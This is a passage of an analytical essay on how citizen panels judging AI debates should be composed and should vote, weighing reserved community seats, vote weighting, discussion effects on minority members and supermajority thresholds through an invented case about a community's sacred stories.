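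Ten seats could still matter if the panellists talk to one another. In the divided version, the 90 outsiders start out 54 to 36 for A and one of the ten community members also supports A, so A leads 55 to 45. If five outsiders switch to B, the panel ties, and a sixth gives B the win. With only one community seat, held by a B supporter, ten outsiders would have to switch for B to win. Luck in the draw also helps B a little. If organisers drew both the ten members and the 90 outsiders at random, B would win about 12 panels in 100, compared with about 2 in 100 when the community has one seat.

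Organisers also need enough volunteers from the community to fill ten seats. With 10,000 invitations and the typical 4 percent acceptance rate, they get 400 volunteers, of whom about four belong to the community. To have 20 community volunteers to draw from, they would need to invite 500 members instead of the 100 that random selection would reach, or 1,000 if members accept half as often as other people.

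### What the panel is for

Steel and colleagues argue that whether the community should have extra seats depends on the panel's aim. Some panels estimate what the public would want if everyone knew the facts and had discussed them. Others only collect concerns, like the eleven focus groups on genomics in British Columbia. In Guelph, Ontario, neighbourhood delegates had to agree on proposals because they were dividing up a small part of the city's budget.

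Their worked example has 50 seats and 15 relevant perspectives, two of which account for 80 percent of the population. On a proportional panel, those two take 40 seats. Even if each of the other ten panellists held a different perspective, the panel would cover only 12 of the 15. An organiser who wants all 15 has to take at least three seats from the two big groups, leaving them with at most 74 percent of the panel. This has almost no downside if the aim is to hear every concern, but it introduces a small bias if the aim is to measure opinion.

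The political scientist James Fishkin argues instead for giving everyone an equal chance of being selected. He developed deliberative polling, in which a random sample of people answer a survey, learn about an issue and discuss it, and then answer the survey again. As Steel and colleagues present his argument, random selection puts political equality into practice because every citizen has the same chance of taking part, and everyone's views count equally under conditions in which people can really think. They also mention another reason for a lottery, that organisers who choose people in other ways may favour those who agree with them. An AI company that convened a panel about its own product would face that suspicion.

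They doubt that the lottery gives citizens equal chances of selection in practice. Some deliberative polls have sampled registered voters, which gives Black Americans a lower chance of selection where officials make it harder for them to register. Organisers might oversample minority voters so that the panel matches the population as it would be in a fairer society.

A debate panel has to issue a verdict by choosing between two fixed answers, and it adds no ideas of its own. In Steel and colleagues' scheme, this places it with the deliberative poll, the only kind of panel for which they prioritize matching the population. On a plain reading, their argument gives the sacred-stories community about one seat in 100, and A wins.

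They would allow more seats where past injustice has distorted the population itself. The Māori journalist Nadine Anne Hura, whom Beausoleil quotes, made this point in warning against demographic representativeness in a country where colonisation had decimated the Indigenous population. But if persecution had cut the sacred-stories community to a third of its natural size, the community could claim only three seats, and A would still average 58.5 votes. They also accept extra seats for people with relevant experience, because such people can improve a decision. This is a strong reason for the first few seats, but by the twenty-first, a new member probably adds a vote and little that the others haven't already said.

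Fishkin's view has a different problem. A plain lottery treats everyone alike, but 37 percent of the panels it produces would hear two AI systems discuss a community with none of its members present, which makes it harder to think well. On a panel of 100, reserving one seat for the community solves this and keeps everyone's chances equal. A second reserved seat makes a member twice as likely to serve as an outsider, and the conflict with equality grows quickly with each further seat, as the last column of the table shows.

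Neither view justifies giving the community 21 seats. Anyone who wants that has to argue that its members have more at stake, which is also the main argument for a separate vote.

### Counting the extra votes

Organisers who seat ten community members still have to decide how much weight to give their votes. If every vote counts equally, A wins 55 to 45, with 4.5 fewer votes than it would have had without the extra seats.

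Organisers could instead weight the votes to match population shares. The ten members hold 10 percent of the seats but make up 1 percent of the population, so each of their votes counts as 0.1 and each outsider's as 1.1. A gets 1 × 0.1 + 54 × 1.1 = 59.5, which matches its support in the population. The same happens with 20 community seats or 50, so the size of the block no longer affects the verdict. The members can change it only by persuading others, and nine outsiders would have to switch, compared with six when every vote counts equally.

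This weighting would be hard to defend to the panel, because an outsider's vote would count 11 times as much as that of a panel member from the community whose stories are under discussion. Spada and Peixoto doubt that people would accept weighted votes, and their doubt applies more strongly here because the weights would reduce the influence of the people most affected.

Organisers could also report the two counts separately, 54 to 36 for A among the outsiders and 9 to 1 for B in the community. This option gives the public the most information. Ten members drawn at random would be enough to show which way the community leans, since seven or more would favour B on about 99 panels in 100. But when the two counts disagree, the panel has no verdict until somebody adds a rule. The rule could let the weighted total decide, with the community's count published beside it, or it could require A to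 win both counts, which is called separate approval.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) draws a distinction that helps in choosing among these options. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual training on people's ratings, the ratings can matter for what they reveal about the answer (the evidence model) or because of who gives them (the authority model). Weighting fits a panel that serves as evidence of what the public would think. Counting ten extra votes in full is easier to justify if the community has some authority over its stories. The distinction doesn't settle how much authority, and in the divided version the difference between 19 and 21 seats decides the result.

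### Simulated juries

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) provides early evidence that the make-up of a panel affects what a machine does. It studies classifiers that detect toxic online comments. Developers usually have several annotators label each comment, then train the classifier on the majority's label. The paper cites earlier work in which a classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, once researchers accounted for labels from outside the majority.

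"Jury Learning" describes a system that learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The operator chooses the makeup of a jury, for instance six men and six women, split evenly among White, Hispanic, Black and Asian American jurors. The program repeatedly draws annotators who fit that makeup, predicts their ratings, and combines the juries' results into one.

Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries with 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as a large toxicity dataset implicitly provides. These juries changed the classification of 14 percent of comments. The model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 rating points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for every juror.

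The make-up of the jury therefore affected the classification of only about one comment in seven. This fits the calculation for the sacred stories, where even quite large changes to the panel do not alter the verdict unless the vote is already close. The figure does not show that the changed classifications were better, and the jurors were predictions, so they never met or discussed anything.

Gordon and colleagues also built a tool that finds the smallest change in a jury's composition that would reverse its decision. The figure of 21 seats above comes from doing the same calculation by hand. Organisers of a real panel could publish that number next to the verdict.

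Later studies differ on how much group traits explain. In 2023 Orlikowski and colleagues gave a model separate components for groups such as age bands and found no improvement over a model without that information or one with the groups shuffled at random. They concluded that such traits can't explain how people annotate. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports a different conclusion using the same toxicity data. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares a newer model with Jury Learning. The newer model predicted ratings at least as well on every dataset, with the clearest gains on safety ratings, where annotators agreed least.

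If age or gender predicts little about how people rate, reserving seats by age or gender adds little new information. The case for reserved seats is stronger for the sacred-stories community, because the question is about the group itself and it is 50 points away from everyone else in the invented numbers. A simulated jury would still need ratings from members of the community. If a developer trained a model on panels that included almost none of them, the developer could not add them later by changing the settings.

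### Who speaks for the community

Asking one panellist to speak for a whole community is unfair and often inaccurate. Baruck points out that organisers can't assume the people they select see themselves as representing the groups that got them selected. The seats added in British Columbia were meant to bring in the province's Indigenous communities in general, but both of the added members belonged to the Nisga'a nation, according to the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Citizens' Assembly gets last members* (2003).

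A panellist can be useful without speaking for anyone else. A member who knows that the elders never agreed to the collector's book can say so whatever the other members think. Extra seats also help with the vote. If the community has one seat, there is a 10 percent chance that its holder favours A, and with two seats the chance that both holders do is 1 percent. Defining the community at the level where it makes its own decisions also helps. The Porirua organisers first planned a national assembly and then one for greater Wellington, a region with six tribes. They settled on Porirua, a city with one tribe, because Māori authority rests with tribes and subtribes and, as Beausoleil notes, Māori are not "one people".

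Communities are divided internally, and extra seats might strengthen whoever already runs them. British Columbia drew its two members from people who belonged to a band or a Métis association or were active in Indigenous organisations. This excluded people whose only tie was a remote ancestor, but also anyone who had lost touch or fallen out with those institutions. Choosing members at random can leave out dissenters too. In the sacred-stories community, a tenth of the members favour A, and ten members drawn at random would include none of them 35 percent of the time.

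Disagreement within the community does at least limit the effect of its extra seats. If 30 percent of the community favoured A instead of 10 percent, it would take more than 33 seats to turn the divided panel against A, and if 40 percent did, it would take more than 50. An evenly split community could not turn the vote with any number of seats. This limit holds only if organisers draw the extra members by lot from the whole community rather than letting its leaders appoint them.

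The hardest objection concerns the choice of groups. Baruck calls this choice highly political and notes that for some topics the relevant group might be the chronically ill, people with an addiction or mothers of two. Steel and colleagues think a panel can't include every group, so somebody has to judge which matter most. Whoever does that for an AI debate can tilt the verdict, and could work out how by using the tool that finds the smallest change to a jury.

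Relying on the lottery alone is also a choice, however, because who is missing then depends on who is on the list of names and who declines. Organisers who add seats can at least make that choice public. In British Columbia, the chair obtained the cabinet's approval and the assembly published its reasons. It added the seats after seeing who was missing, but before the members had begun their work or anyone knew how they would vote. For a debate, organisers could name the affected community and set its number of seats as soon as they have the question, before polling anyone on the answer. If they waited until they knew that the community favoured B by 90 to 10 and everyone else favoured A by 60 to 40, they would in effect be choosing the verdict when they set the number of seats.

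## What happens to a few minority members when the panel talks

In the divided version of the sacred stories case, Debater A leads by 55 votes to 45 when the panel has ten community seats, and six outsiders would have to change sides for B to win. Most of the value of those seats therefore depends on what the panellists say to each other in the hours between the debate and the vote.

### People who judged AI debates

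Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific or technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, with one true and one false statement per pair. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it paid for early research and then gave up on the idea. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one arguing for each statement, over three rounds with turns of at most 100 words.

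The researchers recruited 507 people online. Each person picked a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and picked again at the end. About half began with a false belief about the subject in general, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Among 92 people who read a debate and judged it alone, the share with the right answer rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. About 21 percent switched from wrong to right and 4 percent from right to wrong. People who instead questioned a single AI system arguing for one answer were no more accurate than before, but they became much more confident.

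Carro and colleagues studied voting by taking the answers of people who had read the same debate and sorting them afterwards into 72 groups of three. These people never met. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of the groups before the debate and in 62.5 percent after it. Giving more weight to confident voters raised the figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent.

The debate influenced groups whether most members had begun with the true general belief or the false one, but these starting beliefs still mattered a great deal. Of the 36 groups where most members had begun with the true belief, 30 chose the right statement after the debate. Of the 36 where most had begun with the false belief, only 15 did, twice as many as before the debate.

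Another 127 people read a debate and then joined a text chat with one to three other judges. A researcher opened the chat, encouraged everyone to take part, and closed it after three to ten minutes. Before the chat, 80 people (63.0 percent) had the right answer. Afterwards, 79 (62.2 percent) did, as seven had switched from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71.

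This doesn't prove that voting beats discussion. The 62.5 percent was measured across groups and the 62.2 percent across individuals, and some of the voting groups reused answers that people in the chat experiment had given before they started talking. Majority voting also improves on individuals by arithmetic alone. If three people are each right 60 percent of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 65 percent of the time. On a question of values, the same arithmetic strengthens the more common view, so a panel of 100 nearly always chooses A when 60 percent of the public does.

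For the sacred stories, about one person in ten changed sides after a short chat, but almost equal numbers switched in each direction, so the overall split barely changed.

### AI judges in the minority

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, which let them control who was outnumbered. One set of panels had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. A prompt gave each copy either the true or the false general belief, so that two copies started on one side and one on the other. The copies read the debate, answered, and then discussed the question for three rounds. Judges in the minority after the debate switched 25.1 percent of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2 percent. When the panel had to reach consensus, minority judges switched 53.8 percent of the time and majority judges 5.1 percent.

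Outnumbered judges gave in to this pressure more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Outnumbered copies that started with the true belief abandoned the correct answer in 25.8 percent of cases, while those that started with the false belief moved to the correct answer in 17.7 percent. The pattern was the same in panels of seven, but the rates were lower, at 16.5 and 8.6 percent.

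The researchers also tested mixed panels, with judges drawn from five AI models and each given an invented identity that included a religion and a political affiliation. In mixed panels of seven, outnumbered judges gave way 11.1 percent of the time when their belief was true and 27.8 percent when it was false, the reverse of the pattern in panels of identical copies. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while the accuracy of panels of seven identical copies fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, a drop small enough to be chance. The pattern also reversed in panels of three, but that change could be chance too. Carro and colleagues call these results preliminary. They changed the models and the identities together, so they can't tell which of the two helped.

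The diverse panels seem the better guide to citizen panels, which are also mixed. In those panels, the minority did well when it had the truth on its side. A community member who says that the elders never agreed to the collector's book has that advantage, because other panellists can learn that they were mistaken. But it doesn't help a member who says that the elders' refusal should outweigh other people's curiosity.

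### What carries over to questions of value

Carro and colleagues left out questions of value because such questions have no known answers to check the judges against. They plan to study these questions in a separate paper, using other measures such as bias and fairness.

Their accuracy figures therefore don't apply to a panel on the sacred stories, though the rates of switching might. The researchers picked subjects on which people have weak opinions, and their judges' average confidence before the debate was about 58 out of 100. People probably hold views about religion or free access to knowledge more firmly, so panel members might switch less. But they might also switch more, because several days in the same room is a much stronger influence than a few minutes of typing to strangers.

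Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, come closer to questions of value, but their judges were all AI models. They used 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing those that had divided commenters most. In each debate, two models assigned blame, read each other's reasons, and could revise their verdicts over up to four rounds.

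When both models answered at the same time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in 3.1 percent of the dilemmas against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 0.6 percent against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two models revised theirs in 28 to 41 percent. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 was one of the two that followed earlier speakers most. In pairs that first disagreed and then agreed, the values the models appealed to in their reasons came to overlap 30 to 60 percent more.

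The same judge can look stubborn or compliant depending on whether it has to commit to a position before hearing the others. If people behave similarly, organisers should ask each panellist for a private provisional vote before the first discussion and avoid always calling on the community's members last.

### How much the outnumbered speak

A panellist has to speak to persuade anyone. *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) reports an experiment on how a group's gender make-up and voting rule affect who speaks. The researchers formed 94 groups of five and randomly assigned each group's number of women, from none to five, and whether it would decide by majority or unanimously. Each group had to choose a rule for sharing out money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. The groups talked for 25 minutes on average,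 and the researchers recorded each person on a separate track to measure how long each one spoke.

In a group of five, an equal share of the talk is 20 percent. The table shows the average share for each woman and each man.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
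| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a woman alone among four men did about two thirds of her equal share of the talking, and under unanimity she came close to her full share. Unanimity also helped outnumbered men. A man alone among four women did 28.9 percent of the talking under unanimity, compared with 18.3 percent under majority rule.

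After the discussion, everyone privately named the most influential member. In groups with fewer women than men, a woman got the most votes 13 percent of the time under majority rule and 25 percent under unanimity. No lone woman got the most votes in a majority-rule group. The difference in speaking time statistically accounted for about 59 percent of the effect on influence. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that interruptions follow the same pattern. Under majority rule, the balance of interruptions went against women who were few in their group, and both they and others then saw them as less influential.

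Karpowitz and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rule implies about a group's members. If everyone has to consent, the group can't ignore anyone. Majority rule lets a group go ahead without some of its members, who may conclude that there is little point in speaking.

This seems to conflict with the AI panels, where a consensus requirement doubled the rate at which outnumbered judges gave in. But a group that needs everyone's agreement has a reason both to listen to the person who disagrees and to pressure that person to give in. Karpowitz and colleagues measured talk and perceived influence, not whose preference won, and they acknowledge that unanimity may push minorities to go along. A community member on a panel that needs consensus might speak more and still end up voting for A.

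There is also reason for caution because every participant was white and non-Hispanic, nobody moderated the discussions, and only nine or ten groups under each rule had a lone woman. Assemblies, though, usually have facilitators who try to draw quiet people out. Karpowitz and colleagues suggest that a topic seen as feminine, such as child care, might shrink or reverse the gap. The sacred stories are the community's own subject, so its members might speak about it with unusual authority, or the other panelists might expect them to speak for everyone they know.

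A hundred people can't hold one conversation, so suppose they sit at ten tables of ten. If only one of them is from the community, that person meets nine outsiders at a time, and the other 90 talk about the community without anyone from it. If ten are, organisers can put one at every table so that every outsider meets a community member, but each member is then alone, which is the situation in which the women in the experiment spoke least. If a lone member also got two thirds of an equal share of the speaking time, that would be four minutes in an hour. Seating five members at each of two tables gives them company, but 80 of the 90 outsiders would then meet none of them. Changing the seating every day partly solves this problem.

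The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, whom Karpowitz and colleagues quote, argues that disadvantaged groups often need more than one person in a discussion, even though one is enough in theory to bring in a group's perspective. One reason she gives is that having more people helps bring out the range of views within the group.

### Australian panels on Indigenous and Muslim questions

Australia has held two deliberative polls that gave extra places to the minority being discussed. In February 2001, 400 people spent three days at Old Parliament House in Canberra discussing reconciliation between Indigenous and other Australians. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies, the organisers chose participants at random but deliberately over-represented Indigenous people. Stanford University's *Deliberative Polling® on Reconciliation in Australia* reports that the poll aimed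 to gauge both groups' opinions and that attitudes shifted after the discussions.

Talking with Indigenous participants may have caused the shift, but it could have had other causes. The organisers' *deliberative polling synopsis* mentions that participants also held discussions with experts and leading politicians. Isolating the effect of the Indigenous participants would require comparing tables that included them with tables that didn't. The poll also only surveyed its participants, so nobody had to turn the shift into a verdict.

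The other poll was about relations between Muslims and other Australians. According to Participedia, 41 Muslim participants joined 330 people from the general sample, making up 11 percent of the room, about the same share as ten community seats in a hundred. Participants heard religious leaders, academics, terrorism experts, survivors of terrorism and campaigners against immigration, and the organisers surveyed them again 18 months later. Attitudes appear to have shifted here too, and the cause is just as hard to isolate.

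A third Australian case is often described as one in which a minority's refusal decided the outcome. In 2016 a citizens' jury of about 350 people in South Australia considered whether the state should store nuclear waste from other countries. Around two thirds rejected the idea under any circumstances, and Aboriginal opposition reportedly weighed heavily in their decision. Jurors also doubted the economics of the plan and had little trust in the government to carry it out, so it is hard to know how many votes the Aboriginal opposition changed. Aboriginal communities had opposed the plan publicly, so jurors could take their refusal seriously without having an Aboriginal juror in their discussions. In an AI debate about the sacred stories, Debater B could likewise tell the panel about the community's refusal, whether or not any community members were on the panel.

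### Meeting separately first

Organisers can also let members of a disadvantaged group talk among themselves before or alongside the full meeting. Researchers call this enclave deliberation. Members can find out what they agree on, work out how to explain it, and practise saying it where nobody is likely to talk over them. In Porirua, the Ngāti Toa group did something similar, considering the climate question on its own before the two groups combined their findings.

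Karpowitz, Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond argued for separate meetings of disadvantaged people in 2009. They presented a case study in which participants gained knowledge and political confidence, considered a range of views, and convinced outsiders that their discussion had been legitimate. One case shows that a separate meeting can go well, but not how often it does. The 2012 experiment adds controlled but narrow evidence. Women in all-female groups spoke for longer than women in mixed groups where they were the majority, while men gained nothing comparable from all-male groups. The experiment did not test how the women then behaved in a mixed group, which is what matters for a panel.

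The main objection, best known from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that people who already agree tend to move towards a more extreme version of their view when they talk only to each other. James Fishkin argues that properly run deliberative polls show no such polarisation and that better-off participants don't dominate them, but those polls mix people on purpose. Steel and colleagues note that other researchers have measured unequal participation in deliberative polls, and that organisers have used separate meetings to counteract it.

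In the sacred stories case, polarisation would barely change Debater A's total. One of the ten community members favours A, and if a separate meeting changed that person's mind, the total would fall from 55 to 54. But the only panellist able to tell outsiders that some community members welcome a wider audience would then have stopped saying so. A private vote before the separate meeting would at least record that disagreement. The community members might also return as a bloc that the other panellists distrust. On the other hand, ten people comparing notes are more likely than one to notice that a debater has misdescribed how the stories came to be published, and to agree on who will point it out.

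### How far the vote might move

None of these studies measured how far a few members of an affected community can move a panel that must choose between two answers about values. Their switching rates can still show what kind of movement the result would require. The table applies those rates to the invented vote shares, which already include the effect of the debate. The second and third rows use the one-in-ten rate from the human chat groups. The last two use the rates for panels of three identical AI judges, to show what would happen if panellists gave way to the majority as readily as those judges did. The figures are A's votes out of 100, rounded to the nearest half.

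| What panellists do after the debate | Divided, one community seat | Divided, ten seats | Broad majority, ten seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 59 | 55 | 77.5 |
| One in ten switches on each side | 57 | 54 | 72 |
| One in ten of A's supporters switch, none of B's | 53 | 49.5 | 70 |
| Panellists switch like identical AI judges | 64.5 | 62 | 77 |
| The same, with consensus required | 78 | 76.5 | 85.5 |

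The community comes out level or ahead only in the third row, with ten seats in the divided version. For that to happen, five or six panellists in 100 would have to change sides, all in the same direction. About twice that share switched in the human chat groups, but their switches nearly cancelled out. In the broad majority version, about 28 of the 76 or so outsiders on A's side would have to change sides, which is more than a third, and no group in these studies shifted nearly that much after talking.

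Panellists are most likely to move in one direction when they learn something they didn't know. In the AI debates on factual subjects, 21 percent of lone judges moved towards the truth and 4 percent moved away from it. If A's lead rested on a mistake about the collector's book, a community member who corrected it could plausibly win over the six outsiders that B needs. If the outsiders already had the facts right and gave more weight to open access, the result would more likely shift by two or three votes in either direction, and A would still win.

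## Supermajority and consensus thresholds

Organisers can also keep the same seats and raise the number of votes that an answer needs. On a panel of 100, a supermajority threshold of 80 percent stops Debater A in the divided version of the sacred stories case, whoever sits on the panel. In the broad majority version, A still wins unless the community holds about seven seats. Stopping A helps the community only if the assistant doesn't retell the stories when neither debater wins.

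### Rules that assemblies use

Spada and Peixoto list four guides to running assemblies that recommend a threshold of around 80 percent. They come from the OECD, the Australian facilitators MosaicLab, the organiser Marcin Gerwin and the newDemocracy Foundation, which wrote its guide for the United Nations. MosaicLab reasons that a decision by 51 percent leaves the other 49 percent dissatisfied and likely to protest, which is a worry about large minorities. If only the sacred-stories community objected, 99 percent of the public would be content and A would pass easily.

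The OECD's rule of thumb is that about 80 percent of members should agree that they "would be fine with" a recommendation, which is a weaker test than preferring it. In the divided version, 59.5 of 100 panellists prefer A on average. If half of the other 40.5 could live with A, 79.75 would be fine with it, just under the threshold. If half of A's supporters could live with B, 70.25 would be fine with B, and both answers might pass on a panel whose members were more willing to accept the answer they didn't prefer. Panellists who judge a debate have to pick a winner, so an 80 percent threshold is much stricter for them than in the OECD's guide.

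Ireland's Citizens' Assembly (2018) decided by a simple majority of the members present and voting, with a casting vote for the chair. After its January 2018 votes on how the country should run referendums, a check showed that the recruitment company had brought in seven of the voters without following the agreed method. Seven votes in about a hundred made no difference to the larger majorities, such as the 94 percent who wanted a permanent electoral commission. On four other items, the chair concluded that it was no longer possible to determine the majority view.

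*Collective decision making*, by the British participation charity Involve, sets the standard that members agree on their decisions collectively. It allows both discussion and voting, and gives no numerical threshold.

Assemblies in the permanent citizens' dialogue in German-speaking Belgium normally decide by consensus. Under the decree that parliament passed in February 2019, if several attempts at consensus fail, a four-fifths majority is enough, provided that at least four fifths of the members are present. GrenzEcho (2019), a regional newspaper, reported only the consensus requirement, which it said was meant to give the recommendations the greatest possible legitimacy. Parliament amended the decree after five years. Pesch, a journalist at the broadcaster BRF, and Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), in *The Ostbelgien Model*, describe changes to council terms, the choice of topics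 and the number of assemblies, but none to the voting rule. According to Bürgerrat's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, the assemblies still usually decide by consensus. Their recommendations don't bind parliament, as Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) notes, so a failed vote there matters less than it would on a panel whose verdict an AI company had promised to follow.

In an assembly of 50, the fallback requires 40 members in the room and 32 votes, which is 64 percent of the full membership. Nine of the 40 can block a recommendation by voting against it, and 11 of the 50 can block it by staying away. Attendance can fall that low. The second East Belgian assembly, on inclusion in schools, began in 2021 with 24 people and had 14 at its last session, according to Niessen, Gebauer and colleagues (2022), in *Observation report on the second citizens' assembly*. Most of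 the absent members cited illness or worry about the coronavirus. Measured against the original 24, attendance was too low for a four-fifths vote, so the assembly could adopt recommendations only by consensus.

Niessen and colleagues observed members exchanging arguments and looking for agreement. But small groups worked out most of the points, and the full assembly had little time to examine them. The resulting consensus may exist partly because people outside each group had no chance to object. A community with one seat would then be heard only in the small group where its member happened to sit.

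The voting threshold can determine whether a jury makes a recommendation. In 2024, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics asked a jury of 28 people about assisted dying, and 20 of them (71 percent) supported a change in the law. That was a clear win under simple majority rule, but an 80 percent rule would have required 23 votes, and the jury would have made no recommendation.

### The blocking share

The blocking share is the share of votes large enough to stop an answer from reaching the threshold. If an answer needs a share t of the votes, a group voting together can block it alone only with more than 1 − t of them. On a panel of n people, the group needs at least n − ⌈tn⌉ + 1 votes, where ⌈tn⌉ is the number of votes the answer needs (tn rounded up to a whole number).

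| Rule | Votes needed out of 100 | Votes that block | Votes needed out of 40 | Votes that block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 50 | 21 | 20 |
| Two thirds | 67 | 34 | 27 | 14 |
| 80 percent | 80 | 21 | 32 | 9 |
| 90 percent | 90 | 11 | 36 | 5 |
| Unanimity | 100 | 1 | 40 | 1 |

A community with one seat can block an answer by itself only if the panel must be unanimous. With an 80 percent threshold, blocking answer A would take 21 votes. The community would need about 24 seats to have that many, because a tenth of its members favour A and would not vote to block it.

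A small group seldom has to block alone, though. In the divided version, A averages 59.5 votes, about 20 short of the threshold. It would fall short even if nobody from the community were on the panel, because the outsiders disagree. In the broad majority version, A averages 84.25 votes and wins, although nine in ten community members oppose it.

With k community seats in the broad majority version, A averages 85 − 0.75k votes. With six seats A averages 80.5, just enough, and with seven it averages 79.75, just short. Individual random draws vary by several votes.

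| Community seats out of 100 | A's average votes | Chance that A falls short of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.25 | 10% |
| 6 | 80.5 | 38% |
| 7 | 79.75 | 46% |
| 10 | 77.5 | 71% |
| 15 | 73.75 | 95% |

Seven seats therefore give the community roughly an even chance of stopping A, and about 15 make that nearly certain. Turning a simple majority against A in this version would take 47. With 15 seats for the community, a member would have about 17 times an outsider's chance of serving, compared with 88 times with 47 seats.

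The threshold also reduces the number of people a minority member has to persuade. Suppose the panel has one member from the community and starts at 84 to 16 in favor of A. If that member convinces five outsiders that the collector had no permission to publish, A drops to 79 and fails. Under simple majority rule, the same member would have to convince 34 people just to force a tie.

An 80 percent rule protects a community less when fewer outsiders side with it. The seven-seat result depends on 15 percent of outsiders already doing so. If only 10 percent did, it would take 13 seats to bring A's average below 80, and if 1 percent did, it would take 22.

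### When neither answer wins

If no answer reaches the threshold, the AI assistant still needs a default for what to do when a user asks for one of the stories. The table shows the results of an 80 percent rule on a panel with one community seat, under two possible defaults.

| | The assistant doesn't retell the stories now | The assistant already retells them |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | No verdict, and the stories stay untold | No verdict, and the retelling continues |
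| Broad majority | A wins, and the retelling begins | A wins, and the retelling continues |

Simple majority rule would favour A in all four cases, so in this table the threshold helps the community once and never hurts it.

A supermajority rule hurts the community when its side, B, could have won a majority. Suppose the assistant already retells the stories, opinion is divided, and the community has ten seats. Under simple majority rule, B wins if six outsiders change sides. Under an 80 percent rule, B starts with 45 votes and needs 35 more from the 54 outsiders who favour A. Extra seats could not make up the difference, since B would reach 80 votes only if the community held 80 of the 100 seats, or 87 in the broad majority version. If 60 percent of the public took the community's side from the start, B would win a majority vote but still fail to change anything under the 80 percent rule.

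British Columbia's citizens' assembly recommended a proportional voting system, and the government put it to a referendum in May 2005. According to Schmidt and Aitken, in *Citizens' Assemblies*, the proposal needed 60 percent of the votes, along with majorities in 60 percent of the 79 districts. It won majorities in 77 districts but only 57.7 percent of the votes, so the old system stayed. The 42 percent minority prevailed because it preferred the existing system. It would have lost if the proportional system had already been in place and the vote had been on abolishing it.

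A supermajority threshold protects the default, so it protects a minority only when that minority prefers the default. In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. A supermajority threshold does not treat both options alike, because it favors the default.

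Someone therefore has to choose the default, and that choice can decide the outcome before the debate begins. Using the assistant's current behaviour as the default isn't neutral, because the company controls that behaviour. A company that wanted A to win could have the assistant start retelling the stories a month before the panel met. Postponing the decision has the same weakness. When the East Belgian council that picks topics can't reach consensus or a two-thirds majority, it postpones the decision until its next session. That is harmless for a list of topics, but if a panel postponed the question of the stories, the assistant would keep doing whatever it did before.

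Organisers could instead choose the answer that is easier to reverse. Nobody can take back a story once the assistant has told it to thousands of people, but a later panel can always release stories that were withheld, so the default should be B. People who want to hear the stories would have to wait, which seems a small harm here. This test gives no clear result when both answers do lasting harm, for example when a panel must decide whether an assistant should give medical advice in a small community's language before anyone has checked the translations. Giving the advice would lead some people to act on errors, and withholding it would leave others with no advice at all.

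### For and against a higher bar

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known case for high thresholds in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine a group of n people deciding how many members, m, must agree before the group acts. The external cost, E(m), is the harm a member can expect from decisions the others make without that member's consent. It falls as m rises and reaches zero at unanimity, because nobody consents to a harm without getting something in return. The decision cost, D(m), is the effort the group spends on bargaining and dealing with people who hold out, and it rises with m. The best rule is the m that minimizes E(m) + D(m). One half has no special status in this model, and the best m is higher when the group's decisions can do more damage to a few people.

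People who didn't know whether they would belong to a small community with sacred stories might well choose a high threshold on these grounds. But raising the panel's threshold doesn't lower the community's risk smoothly. In the divided version, almost any rule that requires more than 60 votes usually stops A, while in the broad majority version a rule must require at least 85 to stop A on average. If every outsider favoured A, only a unanimity rule would stop it.

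Buchanan and Tullock also relied on bargaining, in which people who want something badly can compensate those whose consent they need. Panellists who vote on two fixed answers can't make such an offer. B's answer would allow one later, though, because anyone who wanted a story could ask the community for permission and offer something in exchange.

Counting external costs only from the decisions a group takes misses the harm it can do by deciding nothing. Brian Barry's *Political Argument* (1965) gives the example of five strangers sharing a railway carriage that has no sign about smoking. If people may smoke until all five agree on a ban, one smoker can make the other four breathe smoke. If nobody may smoke until all five agree to allow it, one non-smoker can stop the other four. Both cases require unanimity, so who benefits depends on whether smoking is allowed by default.

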